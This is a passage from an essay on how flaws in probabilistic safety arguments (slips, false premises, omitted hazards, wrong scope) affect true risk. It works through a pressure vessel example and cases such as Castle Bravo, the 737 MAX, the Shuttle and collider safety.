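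0.6 × 1/100,000 + 0.4 × 1/1,000 ≈ 4/10,000 a year

which is still four times the limit.

### Omitted hazards

Suppose that corrosion has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting the vessel each year, and that nothing at the plant would stop it. The true risk is therefore just over 1 in 100, a thousand times the stated risk. Better valves wouldn't help. The general formula is

added risk = how often the hazard arises × chance that the existing barriers fail against it

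For corrosion, this is 1/100 × 1. The second term can make a very large difference. Suppose the engineers also forgot about fires next to the vessel, which heat the liquid and raise the pressure once in 10 years. The valves release that pressure like any other, so the added risk is 1/10 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10 million a year. Fires are ten times as frequent as bursts from corrosion would be, but they add only 1/100,000 as much risk.

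A reviewer who suspects an omission but hasn't found it doesn't know either of the two numbers. The report's figures for the valves don't cover hazards that bypass them, so the reviewer has to estimate the risk from outside knowledge, such as how often similar vessels burst.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, turn this idea into a formula. Write P_T for the probability of failure from any cause, which comes from experience with similar systems, and P_K for the probability of failure from the causes that the analysis covers. If the known and unknown causes are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

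P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If vessels of this type burst once in 1,000 years and the report accounts for a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, P_U is about 99 in 100,000 a year. The hazards in the report then make up only 1% of the risk. P_U is an average over all such plants, including those whose reports omit nothing important. If one report in ten omits a serious hazard, and these omissions explain all of P_U, the conditional catastrophe risk at a plant with such a report is ten times P_U, or about 1 in 100 a year.

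The method needs a record of similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli give the example of rockets, whose launch failure rates have levelled off at around 1 in 200, so a new design is unlikely to do better than, say, 1 in 500. They argue that needing a view of the total risk doesn't really restrict the method, because a person without one has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. That seems wrong for a new technology, because the lack of a record is itself a good reason to expect surprises, even though it provides no estimate of their probability.

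Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission separates uncertainty about completeness from uncertainty about parameters and models. It suggests handling incompleteness with measures such as monitoring, feedback and corrective action. A plant can take these measures without estimating the missing risk, but they work only if the hazard gives some warning. For example, regular measurements would show a wall getting thinner, but the first sign that a wall is brittle might be a sudden fracture.

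### Wrong scope

When the plant reuses the report for a second liquid, the figures may not apply. If the new liquid behaves like the old one, the risk is still 1 in 100,000. If it clogs both valves, the vessel bursts at the next demand. Demands arrive at random and average ten a year, so the chance of a year without one is about 1 in 22,000, and a burst within the year is almost certain.

The average depends on how often a change of liquid is dangerous. If one change in 100 clogs both valves and the rest make no difference, the conditional risk is about 1 in 100 a year, and the old figure contributes almost none of it. A reviewer has to estimate how likely the change is to be dangerous from what is known about the two liquids, such as how readily each forms deposits. The more closely the new setting resembles the old one in ways that matter to the valves and the wall, the closer the risk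 is to 1 in 100,000.

### Why the gap grows as the stated risk falls

Calculation errors multiply the stated risk, while omitted hazards add to it. If the stated risk is very small, even a large multiple of it can still be small, but an added risk stays the same size. For example, a third independent relief valve that also fails once in 1,000 demands would reduce the stated risk to 10 × (1/1,000)³, or 1 in 100 million a year, and raise the margin to 10,000.

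| Flaw | Yearly risk with two valves | Yearly risk with three valves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| A slip makes the stated risk 100 times too low | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| One valve fails once in 10 demands | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| A tenth of each valve's failures disable every valve | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Corrosion is missing from the report | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
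| The new liquid clogs every valve | Almost certain | Almost certain |

With two valves, the slip, the bad valve and the shared blockage leave the same risk. Adding a third valve cuts the risk from the slip and the bad valve by a factor of a thousand, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the blockage, because a blocked pipe disables all three valves. So an invalid inference about independence is more like an omitted hazard than like a false premise about a single part.

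A very low stated risk usually comes from multiplying several small numbers. Each extra factor gives more protection against slips and individual bad parts, so more of the remaining risk comes from shared failures and from hazards that bypass all the barriers. If the stated risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, a slip that understates it a hundredfold leaves a risk of one in ten million, whereas an omitted hazard poses the same risk as if nobody had written the argument.

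### When the ordering reverses

The corrosion example is deliberately severe, and real omissions often do much less damage. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the total risk of several technologies early in their use with the part from known risks. The total was about 10 times the known part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, 5 times for the Space Shuttle before its 25th flight, and 3 times for the American Atlas rocket. The two were about equal for the Delta rocket, because its designers had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. For nuclear reactors, the total risk of a core melt was 4 to 10 times the prediction in the first detailed study.

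These ratios are far below the thousandfold increase from corrosion. The Shuttle's ratio is low partly because its known risk was already high. In a later analysis, the total chance of losing the crew on the first flight was about 1 in 12, so a ratio of 5 means that unknown and underrated hazards added about 1 in 15. If the known risk had been one in a billion, the same addition would have multiplied it by more than 60 million. Multiplying a stated risk of one in a billion by 10 is therefore not a sound way to allow for omissions.

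The reactor figures are better evidence against a huge gap. The predicted risk was low, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the total was still no more than about ten times that. But Benjamin and colleagues include hazards that analysts had known about and underrated, so some of the difference comes from false premises. Their ratios also average over a whole technology, so they don't show how much worse the risk was at the plants where somebody had missed something serious.

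Another kind of flaw can leave more risk than an omitted hazard under several conditions. The most common is probably that the omitted hazard is minor. If 99 omissions in 100 are like the fires and one is like corrosion, an omission adds an average risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a tenth of the total risk with the shared blockage. A reviewer who learns only that a hazard is missing should therefore expect less harm than one who learns that the missing hazard bypasses the valves.

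Some barriers also reduce risk by luck. Suppose that an insurer inspects the vessel every year for its own reasons and catches nine in ten thinning walls before they burst. The risk from corrosion then falls to 1 in 1,000, even though the safety argument doesn't rely on the inspection. But a manager might cancel the inspection to save money, and no one could tell from the safety report that the risk had risen tenfold.

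Even a small slip can be dangerous when the margin is thin. If the stated risk were 1 in 12,000, the margin would be 1.2, and on the log-normal assumption 44% of slips would push the risk over the limit. The effect is worse when the margin is physical. Suppose the engineers design the wall to hold 1.2 times its normal working pressure. If a slip makes the wall half as strong as they intended, it will burst the first time the plant brings it up to normal pressure.

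Unlike the earlier slips, that last one changes the vessel as well as the report. When somebody builds or adjusts a system using a wrong number, the margin on the stated risk no longer limits the damage. Suppose the engineers calculate the valves' opening pressure in pounds per square inch, and the report gives the same number in bar, a unit about 14.5 times as large. A technician who follows the report will set both valves to open far above the pressure that bursts the vessel, so neither valve protects it, and a risk stated as 1 in 100,000 becomes a near certainty. A sign error can do the same, for instance by making a controller add heat when it should remove it. Ord and colleagues cite a Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

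Finally, calculation errors might matter more because they are more common. Ord and colleagues think one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess, based partly on how often hospital staff get drug doses wrong. An argument with 30 calculations would then have about a 3% chance of containing an error. Using the log-normal estimate of 2 in 100,000 for P(X|F), calculation errors would contribute 0.03 × 2/100,000, or 6 in 10 million a year. A hazard like corrosion would contribute as much if there were only a 1 in 17,000 chance that the engineers had missed it. So the higher frequency of calculation errors is unlikely to reverse the ordering unless those errors can also change the system, or the omitted hazards are mostly trivial.

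### A bound that treats every flaw as fatal

A cautious reviewer may not want to guess at conditional risks. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives an upper limit from only a claim and the amount of doubt about it. The paper was an attempt to make sense of an informal argument from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the reactor's protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that, since people were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure.

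To test that reasoning, suppose that an expert believes the probability of failure is at most y, with doubt x. If P is the unknown true probability, the expert's belief is

Prob(P ≤ y) = 1 − x

The expert says nothing more about where P might lie. For use in a wider safety case, we need the expected value of P, which is its average over everything the expert thinks possible. We can find the highest average that is consistent with the stated belief in three steps:

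1. If the claim is true, P is at most y. The worst case puts all of that belief, 1 − x, exactly at y. It contributes y(1 − x) to the average.
2. If the claim is false, P could be anything up to 1. The worst case puts all of the doubt, x, at 1, where failure is certain. It contributes x.
3. The average is therefore at most y(1 − x) + x, which equals x + y − xy.

This is the formula for P(X) from the first section with every unknown set to its worst value. The step that treats every flaw as fatal is the second one. The expert has given no information about what happens if the claim is false, so only certain failure is sure to be pessimistic enough. (The doubt x concerns the claim itself. It can be smaller than the chance that the argument has a flaw, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.)

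The result requires very high confidence. To use 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, an expert who claims a risk of 1 in 10,000 needs to be 99.91% confident in that claim. The bound is never smaller than the expert's doubt about the claim, however low the claimed risk. Even an expert who is 99.9% sure that a system cannot fail gets a bound of 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues call the result too conservative for practical use when it rests only on prior beliefs.

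Successful operation improves the bound quickly. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% sure that the probability of failure is below 1 in 2,000. The bound is about 1 in 95 before any tests, about 1 in 330 after one demand without a failure, and about 1 in 1,750 after 50. The early improvement is large because a system that is certain to fail would have failed the first time. However, the demands have to represent real use, and the testers have to recognise every failure. The vessel would meet 50 demands in five years, and surviving them would be good evidence about the valves. It would be much weaker evidence about the wall, because even if corrosion caused failures at a rate of 1 in 100 a year, about 95% of vessels would still be intact after five years.

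#### What knowing the kind of flaw adds

Information about the kind of flaw can replace the assumption of certain failure with a lower ceiling. If c is the highest believable risk when the claim is false, the bound becomes

y(1 − x) + cx

Bloomfield and colleagues (2007) mention this possibility, giving the example of an expert who is sure of not being wrong by more than a factor of 100. They warn that such a claim is harder to defend than the worst case. A reviewer can use the five kinds of flaw to defend it, because each kind leaves different protection in place.

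The vessel's stated risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, with a doubt of 1%. If a flaw could make a burst certain, the bound is about 1 in 100 a year. If the doubt concerns only one valve, or only whether the valves fail independently, the plant still has one valve's worth of protection. The ceiling is then 1 in 100, and the bound falls to about 1 in 9,000, slightly over the limit. If the doubt concerns only an error of at most a factor of 100, the ceiling is 1 in 1,000 and the bound is about 1 in 50,000, comfortably within the limit. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) studies doubtful independence in software, where "pfd" is the probability of failure on demand. It starts from an assessor's probability that the two halves of such a system do no worse together than independence would imply.

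In practice, a reviewer will have several kinds of doubt at once. Suppose that the 1% consists of a 0.9% chance of a slip of up to a factor of 100, a 0.09% chance that one valve is bad, and a 0.01% chance of an omitted hazard that nothing would stop. Taking the ceiling for each gives a bound of about 1.3 in 10,000 a year. The omitted hazard makes up a hundredth of the doubt but 78% of the bound. A good search for missing hazards could bring the total under the limit.

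The ceiling for an omitted hazard stays at 1 until somebody can name a barrier that would probably stop it or point to a record showing that such hazards are rare. When neither exists, a reviewer can calculate how low the conditional risk would have to be for the system to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They use an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15%. They considered it too bold to assume a figure that low without a separate argument.

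## What past failures show about the ordering

In the pressure vessel example, a hazard missing from the report left far more risk than an arithmetic error. That ordering came from fictional figures, so it needs checking against real failures. Those failures fit the ordering only roughly, partly because the flaw people remember is not always the one that caused the harm.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on nuclear tests, the predicted yield was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached several inhabited atolls, and *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) estimates that about 665 islanders received excessive doses. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

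The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked some reactions in the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. They knew that neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but supposedly missed similar reactions in lithium-7. Ord and colleagues repeat this account and attribute most of the explosion's energy to lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, call this account false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024).

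Los Alamos did have a gap in its knowledge of lithium-7. In March 1954 one of its physicists published an estimate of how readily fast neutrons produce tritium from lithium-7, covering only part of the process. By July the laboratory's figure was more than six times as high. But when Los Alamos recently recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, the lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield. A physicist at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect a fault elsewhere in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described the bomb's materials, and think that nobody may ever fully understand the cause. They don't give a figure for lithium-7's share, so readers have to take the result partly on trust, but calculations from two laboratories are still better evidence than a much-repeated story.

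The surprising yield wasn't the main cause of the harm either. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the designers had sent the test's scientific staff an upper limit on the yield eleven days earlier, and that both groups thought 15 megatons was possible. The staff planned to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most likely one. The plans for people near the test therefore allowed for a yield 2.5 times the best estimate.

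The islanders' safety depended on a separate argument about fallout. The planners assumed that dangerous dust would fall from a column 15 miles wide, reaching up to the base of the stratosphere. They expected dust above that height to stay up until it had dispersed and lost most of its radioactivity. Their evidence was a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which researchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. They did not treat this theory as proven, but they calculated that even particles falling freely from the stratosphere, at the normal 5,000 feet an hour, would take more than 12 hours to land and would no longer be dangerous.

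They also added three safety factors:

- They counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6.
- They included particles down to 70 micrometres across instead of 100, which doubled the exclusion area.
- They widened the area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

The actual cloud spread into a cap about 100 miles wide, and large particles fell from it quickly. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching uninhabited islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet consider best, about 90% of the fallout came from the cap and 10% from the column. The safety factors had enlarged the forecast for the wrong part of the cloud. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have contaminated the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test in the same series also produced a huge cap.

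This flaw was a false premise under the five questions, since the planners had considered fallout from the stratosphere and wrongly dismissed it. Yet it left as much risk as an omission would have, because nothing else protected the atolls from that fallout. The 1952 test also shows how a harmless result can support a flawed belief. Monitors had found only traces of fallout outside the danger area after that test, and the planners of Castle Bravo relied on that experience.

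### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, is closer to the corrosion example. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave led the official review of the accident, published in 2009.

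The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence wrote a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces part of the review's summary, which lists two fire risks, the duct that carried the hot pipe and a modification for refuelling in flight. According to the review, a careful safety case would have identified both and prevented the accident.

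The review concluded that the safety case had "missed the key dangers". That could mean the team never listed such a fire, or that they listed it and rated its risk too low. Neither reading gives an error factor to compare with a margin. More accurate figures for the hazards the team took seriously would not have prevented this fire.

*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's explanation. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fleet with a 1 in 30 chance of a catastrophic fire each year would still have a 36% chance of going 30 years without one.

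### Assumed pilot response in the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX carried software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high. A wrong reading from a single sensor could activate it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed this hazard. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

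Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating relied on pilots quickly recognising and counteracting the problem. These assumptions followed guidance from the US aviation regulator, and pilots tried out the hazard in a simulator. But Boeing simulated only the movement of the tail, not a sensor fault that could cause it. Such a fault would also have set off a stall warning and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

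In October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a similar fault on an Ethiopian Airlines flight led to a crash that killed all 157 aboard. The NTSB found that neither crew had responded as Boeing assumed, and noted that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload.

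This false premise did far more damage than the one about the bad relief valve, for two reasons:

- The sensor fault that activated MCAS also set off the alarms that competed for the pilots' attention. A single failure therefore created the danger and weakened the main barrier against it, much as a blocked pipe disables both valves.
- The "major" rating determined how strict the safety requirements for the equipment had to be. The optimistic assumption about pilots therefore also reduced the protection that the design had to provide.

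A reviewer would find the ceiling on this premise by supposing that the pilots never respond correctly, in which case a sensor fault would be very likely to cause a crash. The method from the vessel example works here, but a reviewer who treated the pilots as a safeguard independent of the sensor would have greatly underestimated the chance of a wrong response.

### Reused code and wrong numbers

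The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded on 4 June 1996, less than a minute into flight. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket with a different flight path. One piece of code converted a reading related to sideways speed into a format that could hold numbers only up to 32,767. Ariane 4 stayed below that limit, but Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster and exceeded it. The backup computer ran the same code, so it failed in the same way.

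The Ariane 5 failure resembles the case of the new liquid that clogs both valves. The code had worked on Ariane 4, but that was little evidence that it would work on Ariane 5. The second computer protected the rocket from a random hardware fault, but not from a mistake that both computers shared.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a mix-up of units, a slip that changed the system as well as the report. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the mix-up affected the thruster data. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the data were off by a factor of 4.45. If the mistake had only made a stated risk 4.45 times too low, a margin of 10 would have covered it, but NASA was using the figures to steer the spacecraft.

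Engineers often cite the loss of the Sleipner A gas platform as another disaster caused by a calculation error. Its concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test in 1991. In the standard account, a computer model had underestimated the shear forces in some of the walls by nearly half, so the walls were built too weak. Nobody died, but the builders lost the whole structure.

The model of Sleipner A used a grid that was too coarse in places that mattered, which counts as a false premise under the practical test for calculation errors. Sleipner A is therefore a doubtful counterexample to the claim that slips are mild, though it shows how little error a physical margin can absorb. The Mars spacecraft is a real counterexample. The claim holds only in a narrower form, that a wrong number usually does limited harm while it stays in the report but can be disastrous once somebody builds or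 steers with it.

### A flawed safety argument for a collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, smashes atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Physicists considered several ways in which such a machine might destroy the Earth, including these two:

- **Strange matter.** Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third type, the strange quark. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, and a collision produced a negatively charged clump of it (a "strangelet"), the clump might attract nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet.
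- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a collision tipped a small region into a lower state, that region would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The main reassurance was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and many of them have far more energy than any collider can produce.

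This argument has a gap for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it produces keeps moving fast and is less likely to react with anything. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be much slower.

In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and colleagues tried to close the gap by looking at collisions in open space. Ord and colleagues summarise the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

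1. Cosmic rays collide in space at a rate that physicists can estimate, and those collisions might produce strangelets.
2. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow the strangelets down.
3. New stars would absorb the slow strangelets as they formed.
4. Dangerous strangelets would make those stars explode, so the rate at which astronomers see stars explode limits how often such strangelets can form.

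The result was a risk below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC operated. However, Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the full argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

which is more than a million times the stated risk. Some slips did occur. The physicist Adrian Kent found mistakes in the way that different versions of the paper stated its probabilities.

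#### The observer-selection flaw

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a deeper problem in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. The cosmic-ray argument treats the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions are harmless. But even if such collisions destroyed almost every planet, anyone left to ask the question would be on one that had survived. We therefore can't infer from our own survival that such disasters are rare.

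The problem probably affects some parts of the argument more than others. A distant star could explode without harming anyone on Earth, so astronomers would survive to count it. Vacuum decay would kill any observers it reached, so the absence of past cases is much less informative.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date at which the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before a disaster had reached them. The Earth formed fairly late compared with similar planets, which suggests that disasters are rare. Combining this with an earlier analysis of RHIC, they concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion a year.

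The safety argument was therefore flawed, but its conclusion seems to have been right. The new bound is even lower, though it also has weak points. Ord and colleagues note that it depends on reasoning about observers, a complex model of when planets form, and the earlier RHIC analysis.

### How low the conditional risk must be

One harmless flaw is weak evidence of how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument for another collider failed. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Ord and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a total risk of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. That limit falls to 0.015% if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and to 0.005% if it is 0.3%, as in the calculation for RHIC's 30 steps. These limits count only people already alive, and including future generations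 would lower them.

The physics gives some reasons to expect a very low value. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make a dangerous process exist. For strangelets to destroy the Earth, strange matter must be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider must be able to produce negatively charged clumps of it, and those clumps must react often enough to grow. If each condition independently has a 10% chance of being true, the chance of all three is 0.1%, which is just under the limit of 0.15% but above the tighter ones. For black holes, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave several layers of argument, and a disaster would require every layer to fail.

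However, the three conditions may not be independent. Ord and colleagues point out that physicists understand strange matter poorly and that models of it disagree widely about its stability and charge. All three conditions could become more likely together if a safety argument fails because physicists are wrong about strange matter, but none does if it fails because somebody copied a number wrongly.

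This is why it helps to split P(X|¬A) by kind of flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a flaw is 0.3%. Nearly all of that, 0.29%, comes from slips and gaps in reasoning that leave a one in a million chance of disaster. The other 0.01% comes from physics that nobody has considered, with a 0.1% chance of disaster. The total risk is

0.0029 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.0001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.03 × 10⁻⁷

which is within the limit of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of disaster from unconsidered physics is 1% instead of 0.1%, the total is about 10⁻⁶ and exceeds the limit. The disagreement then comes down mostly to the figures for missing physics. Physicists can say something useful about those, for example by listing what would have to be true for an unknown process to be dangerous here and harmless in nature.

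### What accident records leave out

Accident investigators start with a disaster and look for the flaw behind it. Their findings can show how often each kind of flaw appears among disasters, P(Fₖ|X). A reviewer needs the reverse, P(X|Fₖ), which is the chance of a disaster given the flaw. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(X|Fₖ) = P(Fₖ|X) × P(X) / P(Fₖ)

Accident reports don't show how common each flaw is among all arguments, P(Fₖ), including those where nothing went wrong. Suppose that inquiries blame omitted hazards for eight disasters and slips for two. If 8,000 arguments had omitted a hazard and 20 contained a slip, the conditional risk would be 0.1% for an omission and 10% for a slip, even though omissions were blamed for four times as many disasters.

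The 737 MAX shows how hard it is to count the harmless cases. Every flight of the original design relied on the same assumption about pilots. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same sensor fault, but a different crew switched off the electric control of the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely. The NTSB describes three flights with the fault, two of which crashed. It studied those flights because of the crashes, so two in three is probably too high an estimate of how often the fault would be fatal.

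Colliders are an extreme case. RHIC's first five years without a disaster can't simply be taken as evidence of a low conditional risk, because nobody would have survived a disaster to record it.

Even without a full count of harmless flaws, the overall disaster rate sets a limit. Disasters that involve a flaw can't outnumber all disasters, so

P(X|F) ≤ P(X) / P(F)

If a flaw is common and disasters are rare, the flaw must usually be harmless. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed. If slips are nearly as common in safety arguments, an argument with a slip can't, on average, be much more dangerous than the average safety argument. This is better evidence that slips are usually mild than any list of accidents.

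The same reasoning applies to omitted hazards. Almost every analysis of a complex system probably leaves something out, so the average omission must be fairly mild too. But an average can be low even when a few cases are disastrous, so the limit does not apply to the rare omission that bypasses every barrier.

### Evidence that includes the successes

Launch records include successful flights as well as failures. Benjamin and colleagues compiled the records of 19 families of launch vehicle that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Five of the 19 first launches failed. In the 15 families with at least five launches, 21 of the 75 launches that made up each family's first five failed, or 28%. Across all launches, the rate was about 7%. Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of such improvements to engineers finding and fixing hazards they had missed or underrated. In the four programmes they examined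 closely, the total risk halved after about 40 flights.

These figures give the risk of flying a new design, whether or not its safety analysis is flawed. They don't show how many analyses were flawed, so they can't give P(X|F) directly, but they suggest that a small stated risk for an untested rocket deserves little trust.

#### Nuclear reactors

Reactors have a longer record, with three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years by the end of 2012. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, compared with a predicted rate of one per 20,000. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%, but three accidents are too few to measure the true rate well.

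Of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a risk that analysts already knew about. The original study's estimate of the chance that emergency cooling would fail did not account for the inadequate diagnostic equipment in Three Mile Island's control room. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a type that risk analyses did not then cover. Counting Fukushima alone gives about one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. The analysts therefore seem to have estimated the hazards they included well, and most of the underestimate came from hazards they left out.

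Also, the prediction was for reactors in the United States, while Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. Some of the gap may therefore come from applying an American estimate to the whole world.

#### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle is a rare example of a system with both a series of risk estimates and a later attempt to work out the true risk at each launch. Analysts made that attempt after the losses of Challenger and Columbia, using what they had learned from the accidents and the other flights.

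| Date of estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Limited model of launch and landing |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar model, with the parts not combined |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full models after the loss of the Columbia |
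| In hindsight, for the first flight | 1 in 12 | Full model adjusted to the original design |

The 1982 estimate was about 80 to 800 times lower than the hindsight figure, a much bigger gap than the factor of 5 that Benjamin and colleagues give for the period before the 25th flight. Their factor compares the total risk with what a detailed analysis could have predicted at the time, not with published estimates. A reviewer who multiplied the 1982 estimate by 5 would still have greatly underestimated the risk.

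Hindsight estimates can be too high, because analysts give full weight to hazards that have already killed people. But the Shuttle's flight record doesn't contradict the estimate of 1 in 12 per flight. That risk implies about two losses in 25 flights, and NASA lost one Shuttle, Challenger, on the 25th. With that risk, the Shuttle had about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. Those successes were evidence of safety, but not nearly enough to support an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

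The risk also changed as NASA altered the Shuttle. Redesign after the Challenger accident cut it by about 40%. To comply with a workplace safety rule, NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank. More debris then struck the spacecraft, and the chance of losing the crew rose by about 80%. An estimate made before that change would have had the wrong scope afterwards, even though the Shuttle still looked the same.

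NASA knew about the hazards that caused both fatal shuttle accidents. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that foam from the tank could damage the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues say that NASA underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had succeeded and partly because nobody had properly tested the models of foam damage across the full range of flight conditions. Under the five questions, these underestimates count as false premises, like the planners' belief about fallout in 1954. A reviewer who looked only for hazards that nobody had listed would have missed all three. It is more useful to ask, for each known hazard that an argument dismisses, what would stop a catastrophe if the reason for dismissing it were wrong.

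## Which kinds of flaw get past review

People usually check a safety argument and fix the flaws they find before anyone relies on it, so a decision-maker has to worry about the flaws that remain. Review changes the mix of flaws as well as their number, because reviewers catch some kinds much more easily than others. An analyst who repeats a multiplication will get a different answer if the original was wrong, but a reviewer can check every hazard on a list without noticing that one is missing.

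### How review changes the mix

Suppose that a new safety argument has a 5% chance of containing a calculation error, a 5% chance of containing a false premise and a 5% chance of omitting a hazard. If reviewers catch a share cₖ of the flaws of kind k, and the authors repair everything the reviewers catch, the chance that the argument still contains a flaw of that kind is

P(Fₖ) × (1 − cₖ)

The catch rates in this table are invented, like the starting chances.

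| Kind of flaw | Chance before review | Share caught | Chance after review | Share of surviving flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 4% |
| False premise | 5% | 60% | 2% | 35% |
| Omitted hazard | 5% | 30% | 3.5% | 61% |

Omitted hazards grow from a third of the flaws to about 61% of them, although reviewers have found some of those too.

In the pressure vessel example, the reviewers caught 62% of the flaws but removed only a third of the risk. The yearly risk of catastrophe given each flaw was about 2 in 100,000 for a slip, 1 in 1,000 for a bad valve and 1 in 100 for corrosion. Multiplying each by the chance of that flaw and adding the results gives a total risk of 5.5 in 10,000 before review and 3.7 in 10,000 after it.

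That result depends on the omitted hazard being as bad as corrosion. If most omissions are minor and the average one adds a risk of only 1 in 10,000 a year, false premises make up about 85% of the remaining risk.

When all three kinds of flaw start out equally common, omitted hazards are the most common survivors as long as reviewers catch a smaller share of them than of the others. The exact catch rates therefore matter less than the assumption that reviewers are worse at noticing omissions, and that assumption needs evidence. With the rates in the table, more false premises than omitted hazards would survive only if the chance of an omission started below about 2.9%.

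### Reviewers who share the authors' list

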